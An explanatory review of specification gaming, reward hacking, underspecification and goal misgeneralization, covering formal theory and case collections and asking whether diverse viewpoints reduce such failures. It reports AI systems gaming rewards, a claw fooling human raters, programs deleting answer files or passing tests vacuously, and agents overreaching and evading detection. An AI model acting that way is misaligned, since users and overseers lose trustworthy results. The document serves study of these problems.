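# Specification gaming and underspecification in learned systems, and whether diverse human perspectives reduce them

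## What specification gaming and underspecification are, and why diverse viewpoints might matter

Specification gaming is behavior by an artificial intelligence system that satisfies a task as its designers stated it without achieving what they intended. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that the company OpenAI used in 2016 to test learning systems. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course, but the OpenAI team assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) reports that the agent (the program steering the boat) instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and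 went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

A related problem, underspecification, arises when the objective and the training data leave open which of several behaviors a system will learn. Most proposed remedies for the two problems are technical, but one is to include people with a wider range of viewpoints in writing the objectives and judging the results.

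The boat agent learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a home robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The result of training is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Nothing in this procedure represents the purpose behind the reward. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a tiny version of the boat race on a five-by-five grid, where the agent loses one point for every move and gains three for entering an arrow tile from the correct side. Stepping on and off a single tile therefore nets one point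 every two moves, with no progress around the track, and an agent trained only on those points learns to do this.

### From intention to behavior

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they build into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For the boat, these were a fast finish, the game score, and circling in a lagoon, respectively.

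What designers want differs from what they specify because they usually have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. In the dungeon game NetHack, as Dharna and colleagues explain, the real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents reach that goal so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore train them on the game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone, are hard to state at all.

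The learning environment is part of the specification too. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. Someone who checked only the scoring rule could have found it reasonable. The learned behavior can also differ from the design, because a system trains on a limited set of situations and several policies may do equally well on all of them.

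### Four failures of one cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced a fictional office-cleaning robot that illustrates the failures discussed here. If its designers notice that cleaning well uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for bleach used, it can earn more by pouring bleach down the drain than by cleaning. An objective is misspecified when it ranks some unwanted behavior above the wanted one, as this one does. Misspecification is a property of the objective, while specification gaming is something a system does, so the flaw can go unnoticed until a system is capable enough to exploit it.

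If the robot instead earns reward when it sees no mess, it can close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a similar case in simulation. A robot on a grid of 25 cells could carry four pieces of dirt to a bin or throw a rug over them, and its reward came from a simple sensor that counted a covered cell as clean. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, having covered dirt twice and delivered none. This score overstates its success, since 20 cells counted as clean before it moved. The zero deliveries are more informative, though they come from one robot on one floor plan.

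Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", particularly when a system exploits a reward or a score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for behavior during training. It studies specification gaming after deployment, when a finished model exploits flaws in the task a user gives it. Sycophancy, or telling users what they like to hear, is one documented form.

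Underspecification can occur without a bad incentive. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data (examples of the same kind as the training data, kept back for testing) but behave differently in use. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. Suppose the robot practices throwing things out in offices that contain only candy wrappers and paper cups. Two copies that differ only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values, could both pass every test, but in a real office one might set a stray phone aside while the other puts it in the bin.

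This suggests that comparing identically trained models can help tell the two problems apart. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where the training data favor the wrong solution, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Identically trained models should all share that kind of defect. When the training process is underspecified, they differ on stress tests, which probe behavior that the ordinary test leaves out. Real cases can be close to the border between the two. When Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, the one that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and the honest one 23.9. These scores were too close to separate the policies, and hiding dirt was easier to learn.

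If the robot is given a correct reward, only for dirt that reaches the bin, but is trained in offices where the dirt always lies along the far wall, it may learn to go to the far wall and vacuum there. In a new office, it will then drive past dirt in the middle of the room. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for a system that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its training feedback was correct. A robot that got stuck in the new office would show a different failure, a loss of capability. In the standard demonstration, a platform game always placed a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

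Goal misgeneralization has the same cause as underspecification, since two goals fit the training situations equally well and an arbitrary factor determines which one the system learns. Unlike in gaming, the unwanted behavior can score poorly. The circling boat collected more reward than a boat racing as intended. Shah and colleagues tested an agent from another team's work that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they swapped in a guide that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it even as its reward fell further below zero.

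Experiments allow a cleaner test of whether a failure is a specification problem or a robustness problem. In the *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each environment a performance measure hidden from the agent. A failure is a robustness problem if the visible reward matches the hidden measure, and a specification problem if the two differ. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the hidden measure, and both problems can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

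### Human judgment as the objective

Instead of writing the reward themselves, designers can use human feedback, since people can often recognize a good result that they could not have defined beforehand. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of comparisons in which people watched two clips and chose the better attempt. Chatbot developers collect the same kind of judgment on pairs of answers. But a system can also game human judgments. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robotic claw through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

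Nobody can rate every attempt, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human ratings, and then train the main system to score well on its predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the change as one from hand-written rewards to learned models of preference. The usual choice, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

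P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and a system that only maximizes the score will give answer A every time. The other 30 percent have no effect on which answer it gives, whether they were careless or noticed something the majority missed.

### The case for diverse viewpoints

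The hypothesis is that a specification is harder to game, or leaves less unintended variation, when people with different viewpoints help write it or judge the results. The comparison is with an equally large and skilled group of like-minded people. NIST, the US standards agency, endorses a version of this hypothesis in its guidance on AI risk. It argues that diverse teams share their assumptions more openly, which makes a technology's implicit purposes explicit and gives people a chance to notice problems.

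Diverse viewpoints might help in three ways. First, people might name considerations that whoever wrote the rule left out. A manager who writes "keep the floors clean" may forget that a bucket of water is dangerous in a room full of electronics, but a technician who works there probably would not. Second, people might settle what an ambiguous rule should mean. If two colleagues disagree about whether an old notepad is trash, they have found an ambiguity that the robot would otherwise resolve arbitrarily. That helps only if somebody records the disagreement and acts on it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, object that the standard practice of majority voting discards the minority's labels, sometimes those of the people who know most, as in the labeling of hate speech. Third, people might spot exploits, either by trying to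 break the system before release or by reporting what it does afterwards. For example, judges who looked at the claw from different angles would have caught the exploit.

These routes do not cover every failure. The OpenAI team did not know that targets reappear and that three of them are within reach in one lagoon. A keen CoastRunners player might have told them, but a panel of mixed nationality and politics that had never played the game probably would not have. Goal misgeneralization is harder to address, because the reward is already right and rewording it would not help. Varying the training situations does help (the coin agent went wrong less often when the coin's position varied more), but people contribute to that variety only if they think of situations the designers did not.

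So it matters how a group's members differ. Background, expertise and values can vary separately, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, warn against treating one as a stand-in for another. People in a demographic group are more likely to have certain knowledge, but any one of them may not. Common measures of diversity can also mislead. An index of how evenly a panel divides among four groups would score two panels the same if one had 60 percent of its members from the dominant group and none from a marginalized group, and the other had those shares reversed. The paper does report a benefit that doesn't depend on differences in knowledge. People in visibly mixed groups are less likely to assume that everyone already knows what they know, so they share more of it. Across studies, however, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga found that the overall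 effect of diversity on group performance ranged from positive to slightly negative.

Adding different viewpoints is not the same as adding people. If each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing an exploit, ten reviewers will miss it about 35 percent of the time and fifty will miss it about once in 200. But if all fifty watch through the same camera, or share training that never taught them to look where the exploit is hidden, the extra reviewers barely reduce the chance of a miss. Only a different kind of reviewer removes that shared blind spot. A fair test of diversity therefore has to hold the number of reviewers constant.

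### What would count as evidence

The exploit rate is the share of runs in which a system games its specification. The most direct evidence that diverse viewpoints reduce gaming would be a lower exploit rate when a diverse group has worked on the specification than when a comparable but less diverse group has. For underspecification, it would be less variation in behavior among systems that follow the same rule or come from the same training process.

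Such effects may be hard to detect. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised exploit rates from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. By a standard power calculation, an experimenter would need roughly 300 runs per condition to detect a halving of the higher rate and nearly 8,000 to detect a halving of the lower one. The experiment would also need more than one group of each kind. If one diverse group and one uniform group each write a single specification, even a million runs would compare only two documents and reveal little about how the two kinds of group differ. Participants must also be able to make the choices that diversity might affect. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss an experiment that found no less bias in the code of female and minority engineers. Those engineers worked alone on a prediction task, and the experimenters had already fixed its goal, data and success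 measure, so the result could not show what diverse teams do when they choose the objective.

Fairness and user satisfaction are different outcomes from reduced specification gaming. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented public engagement as a way to balance power over how AI develops. That can justify participation even if exploit rates don't change. A rule that everyone helped to write can be fair and still full of loopholes. Satisfaction is a worse measure because a system can game it, as happened when the people who watched the claw were satisfied.

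There are several kinds of evidence. Formal arguments show what follows from stated assumptions, such as that a certain kind of objective must admit exploits, but not how often real systems meet those assumptions. Collected cases prove that a failure can happen and often show how, but they can't be used to estimate failure rates because nobody counts the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Controlled experiments measure rates and can isolate causes, though only for the tasks and models tested. Surveys record what people notice, prefer or disagree about. This helps show whether a group has anything to add to a specification, but not whether the resulting system behaves better. Field observation tracks participation in working organizations, where budgets and authority determine whose suggestions are kept, but it rarely includes a comparison group.

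## Formal results on incomplete and gameable objectives

Much of the theory of gameable objectives starts from Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. People now usually quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

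*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the failures that Goodhart's law covers. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a basketball example of each.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting partly on noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3. Suppose a score is the sum of true ability and an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution centered on zero. Candidates who score 4 then have an average ability of 2. Choosing high scorers still raises average ability, but by less than it raises the average score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

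Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, argues that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change in behavior is sharp.

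In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a measure that has no effect on the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score answers by their length, and training on that score produces longer answers that are no better.

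In adversarial Goodhart, another party has a reason to corrupt the measure, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height. Adding measures helps with some Goodhart failures more than others. A coach who also tests fitness and ball skills will select less on noise. But if applicants report every measurement themselves, adding weight and wingspan doesn't help, because they can lie about those too.

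### Hackable pairs of objectives

The taxonomy describes how proxies fail, but it gives no test for whether a particular proxy is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a strict one. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

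where J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards a policy can expect under the two functions. Switching from one policy to the other then improves the proxy and worsens the true result. If the set contains no such pair, the two functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If a policy is a list of rooms to clean, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no list that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

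The two-room reward is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy gets an average proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner. The second gets a proxy reward of 0 but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any two reward functions are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), unless the two are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent reward functions rank all policies identically, and a trivial one gives every policy the same value.

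The theorem is so strong because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each action in each situation is weighted by the number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, with later times counting for less. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these weights, and each reward function has a direction in which value rises. If two functions have different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. When every small change to a policy is possible, that step leads to another policy. Two functions avoid this only if they have the same direction, which makes them equivalent.

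Restricting the set of policies weakens the result only if it removes those small steps. The result still holds for policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, and for policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow small steps in every direction. It does not hold for a finite set of policies. The gaps between the policies make it possible to turn the direction of the true reward slightly, until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. This gives an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

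*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies of unequal true value, for instance, a proxy can only preserve their order, reverse it or rate them equal. The corrected theorem still guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and a designer who does not know the true reward may be unable to recognize it. A language model is also closer to the continuous case than the finite one, because it assigns adjustable probabilities to its outputs.

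The definition is also strict in ways that matter little in practice. It counts two rewards as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the policies. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would score badly on its proxy and very well on what people care about. That makes the two rewards hackable, but training is very unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not show whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

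In another respect the definition is lenient, because it does not count ties. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that ties are a large part of the problem. An evaluator compresses many features of an answer into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score, and training favors whichever is easier to produce. This is a hypothesis, not a theorem, but it describes how an underspecified score can lead to gaming.

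Conflicts of this kind can remain even when the reward is correct. Some agents plan with a world model, an internal simulation of how their environment responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large policy sets, an inaccurate simulation will also rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, except in trivial and equivalent cases. Here, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee that the agent avoids this problem. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes tolerating small errors and limiting how far ahead the agent plans.

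### Objectives that leave something out

Hackability concerns whether a harmful step exists, while *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines where optimization ends up when an objective omits things people value. In its model, people want more of each of the world's several attributes, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as possible.

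Suppose the office-cleaning robot has 100 minutes and spends *a* minutes on floors and *b* on desks, with *a* + *b* = 100. The true value of its work is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra minute on the same job is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only the minutes spent on floors.

| Minutes on floors (a) | Minutes on desks (b) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
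| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

A robot that starts at 20 minutes makes the office better off until it reaches 50. Beyond that, the office gets steadily worse, and past 80 it is worse off than when the robot started, even though the proxy rises throughout. Someone who tested the proxy only between 20 and 50 minutes would have found it reliable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The true value can still end higher than it started. If floors mattered three times as much as desks, making the true value 3√a + √b, that value would rise from 22.4 to 30.0, just below its peak of 31.6.

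Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives true value below any chosen level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs for each attribute are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The robot example fails the second condition because the robot cannot spend less than zero minutes on desks, so true value never drops below 10. An attribute like the safety of the people in the building can fall much further.

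When both conditions hold, choosing different attributes for the proxy does not fix it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a recommendation system whose designer cared about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing a proxy built on revenue and engagement raised true value at first and later lowered it. They then tried every other pair, and each eventually left people worse off than at the start.

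They also analyze two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. This is safe, but in the cleaning example it would hold desk cleaning at 80 minutes and leave no time to improve the floors. The other is to revise the proxy as conditions change. When floors get 20 minutes, an extra minute on them is worth about twice as much as one on desks, so it makes sense to reward floor cleaning. When floors get 50 minutes, the two are worth the same, and someone should stop the robot or change its reward. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy. If the robot might do this, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

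Later theory has concentrated on when to stop optimizing a proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimization of the proxy increases. Researchers have also measured such curves in language models. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, since that would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. With any smaller amount of information, there is still some proxy on which a suitably constrained agent improves on the status quo.

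### How far a proxy can be trusted

People choose a proxy reward because it works under ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines proxies relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it achieves less true reward than the base policy.

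One of their cases is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars help regulate the flow. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The total commuting penalty was about 25 times as large as under the base policy.

This definition sets a more useful threshold than the one from Skalse and colleagues. A mediocre result does not count as hacking, and neither does a reward that was never a sensible proxy. It also leads to a guarantee. Measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations, and let D be the χ² divergence, a number that grows as the new policy visits situations and takes actions that were rare under the old one. Then

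true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

If the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.8, a proxy improvement of 0.5 with a divergence of 0.36 guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.175. If the same proxy improvement requires a divergence of 1, the bound is −0.125, so true reward may have fallen. A better proxy allows more divergence before true reward can fall. At a correlation of 0.95, the same proxy improvement with a divergence of 1 guarantees a true reward improvement of about 0.2.

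Two later papers build on this idea. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a reward repaired with feedback is not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

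In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too much is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the probability of extreme gaps between the measure and the goal.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies similar reasoning to language models. Developers who train a model on human feedback usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy as true value plus an error and ask whether the penalty keeps the error under control.

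Limiting KL divergence fails if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the score overrates the original model's outputs by at least t with probability 1/t². A new policy could behave exactly as before except that once in 100,000 outputs it produces one that is overrated by a million. Its average score rises by 10, its true quality hardly changes, and its KL divergence is only about 0.00016. If the tail were light, with a probability of e^−t instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10. The χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, is about 100 for the heavy-tailed policy, so limiting it would restrict this change much more.

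By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. In the two open reward models they examined, scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because they observed scores rather than errors, and they expect errors in practice not to be independent of quality. A bounded reward, such as a rating on a fixed scale, rules out the catastrophic case but can still be hackable, as in the cleaning examples.

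### Why objectives stay incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on economics and law to explain why designers cannot just write everything down. Scholars in those fields have long treated complete contracts as practically impossible. People fail to imagine every circumstance, and working out terms for the ones they do imagine takes time and money. Some things that matter cannot be verified or even described clearly. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so the paper concludes that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

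Incomplete contracts between people still work because courts and customs fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Adding a penalty for broken vases would not be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical supplies, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult norms from outside their reward functions, but they do not show how to build one.

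The contract literature also gives a reason not to reward something just because it is easy to measure. Paying teachers by their students' test scores can draw effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to score. A fixed salary may work better, even though the scores are informative. Similarly, if designers cannot reliably reward a self-driving car for courtesy to other drivers, they may need to reward speed less strongly than they could.

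### What adding considerations can achieve

These models give some support to the idea of completing a specification by asking more people what it lacks. Suppose a colleague points out that the cleaning robot's reward ignores desks, and the designers add them at half their proper weight. The proxy √a + ½√b is highest at 80 minutes on floors, where the true value is 13.4. That is much better than the 10.0 from leaving desks out, and close to the best possible 14.1. The form of the addition also matters. If the designers simply add up the minutes, the proxy a + b equals 100 for every division of time. The objective is then underspecified, because it no longer favors any division, including the one that neglects the desks.

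Partial lists can help too. If the robot must also empty the bins, with the same diminishing returns and the same 100 minutes in total, the best possible value is 17.3. Optimizing a proxy that covers only floors yields 10.0, and one that covers floors and desks yields 14.1. The result improves steadily because the value from neglected bins cannot fall below zero. If the forgotten item is keeping water away from the electronics, and one mistake does more harm than all the cleaning does good, a list with two of the three items may end as badly as a list with one. The outcome therefore depends on whether the contributors name the omitted item that can go most wrong, which a long list of minor additions may miss.

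Ordinary experience is a poor guide to what a proxy reward is missing. Drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a penalty for doing so would barely change the correlation between proxy and true reward in normal traffic. A designer who judged additions by how well they improved predictions on existing data would probably discard the penalty, even though it would have blocked the exploit. This is the theory's best argument for consulting people with unusual knowledge of how things go wrong. It does not establish that a diverse group is more likely to supply that knowledge, which is a question for formal work on groups. These models also assume a single true objective, which a group may not share.

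No realistic number of additions will make an objective withstand unlimited optimization. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy under controlled conditions, then validating the policy before deployment. The omitted-attribute model likewise supports revising the objective repeatedly over trying to perfect it once. Both approaches give contributors a continuing role in judging results.

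Real training, however, stops before it reaches the optimum, often at a policy that scores far below the best available even on the proxy. In the cleaning example, the flawed proxy has done some good if training halts anywhere between 20 and 80 minutes. An incomplete specification may therefore work well for years, until a more capable system optimizes it harder.

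## Collections of real cases and what they can show

Until 2018, researchers in digital evolution mostly shared their stories of specification gaming by word of mouth. In this field, a computer copies candidate designs with random changes and usually keeps those that do best on a fitness function, an automatic score that serves as the reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They were collecting surprises, so only two of their four categories amount to specification gaming. These cover fitness functions that measured the wrong thing and bugs that the evolved designs exploited. The other two cover results that exceeded expectations or resembled something in nature.

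In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing lists into one public spreadsheet. It began with 30 examples, and anyone can submit more through a form. Krakovna accepts only cases of specification gaming, not every surprising behavior. The list had grown to about 60 examples by the time Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues published their review, *Specification gaming* (2020). They concede that nobody has an objective way to tell an unwanted exploit from a brilliant solution, such as the move that astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

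Two newer collections cover AI agents, here meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organization that tests advanced models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. METR leaves out cases from tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

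In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both. A Claude model does part of the grading, although nearly half the incidents come from Anthropic's reports on its own Claude models.

The largest collection is Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website from July 2026 with 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, drawn from the programming site GitHub and the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. The site describes these as "Reports, not verified events." A language model labeled the reports, and one report can have several labels. Only 217 reports (6.0 percent) are labeled "reward hacking", while 1,566 (43.4 percent) are labeled "overeagerness". The site rates the harm as negligible in 40.7 percent of reports, minor in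 38.1 percent, significant in 17.1 percent and severe in 3.4 percent, with the rest unrated.

The collection's name therefore describes only a small part of it. Adding the labels for faked metrics (87) and tampering with tests (45) brings the total to at most 349 reports, or 9.7 percent. Including sycophancy would add at most 328 more. Whether overeagerness belongs with these labels is debatable. An agent that deletes a user's files to finish a job may be doing what its training rewarded, which was finishing jobs. But if the user had told it to leave the files alone, it violated the user's specification instead of satisfying it.

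Other collections use different criteria for what to include. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), for instance, search public sources for cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. Comparing the sizes of such collections reveals little, because they cover different kinds of cases.

### Considerations left out

Sorting the cases by cause gives some idea of who might have prevented them. Any such judgment relies on hindsight, and Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened.

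Peter Krcah, a contributor to their collection, tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. His first fitness function measured the greatest height of a creature's center of gravity, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started lowest got above the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but those creatures still did not jump. They had a large head on a long pole, and they toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

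Krakovna and colleagues describe the same loophole in a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the arm turned the block over. Anyone who knew one of these cases could have foreseen the other, which is a good reason to keep lists. A reviewer needs to be familiar with past exploits to do this, but doesn't necessarily need a different background or different values.

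A similar gap appeared when researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs. They gave it a broken sorting program and checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The people who wrote the tests had human programmers in mind, and no human programmer would have submitted such a program. A professional software tester might well have caught the problem, since testers routinely check empty inputs and outputs.

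Expertise helps less when a missing requirement seems too obvious to state. William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms in the same place. After the physicists changed the model to rule that out, the next result violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The team combined two disciplines, but neither side anticipated either result.

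In a related case, Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert who examined them said nobody with even the smallest experience of seismic data could consider them a solution. An outside geologist could have caught this exploit before anyone relied on the layouts, but might not have predicted it from the criterion alone. Lehman and colleagues conclude that experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they do not think to exclude them. If so, designers will learn more by showing experts early results than by asking them for a complete list of rules.

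### Flaws in the simulator or grader

Sometimes the specified goal is sensible, but the software that measures it has a fault. In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the fitness function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

In 1997, Robert Feldt found a less visible fault while evolving control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. The controllers were applying a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot. A naval pilot would have found nothing wrong with the scoring rule, and a programmer familiar with numerical overflow might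 have found the fault, but only by inspecting the force calculation.

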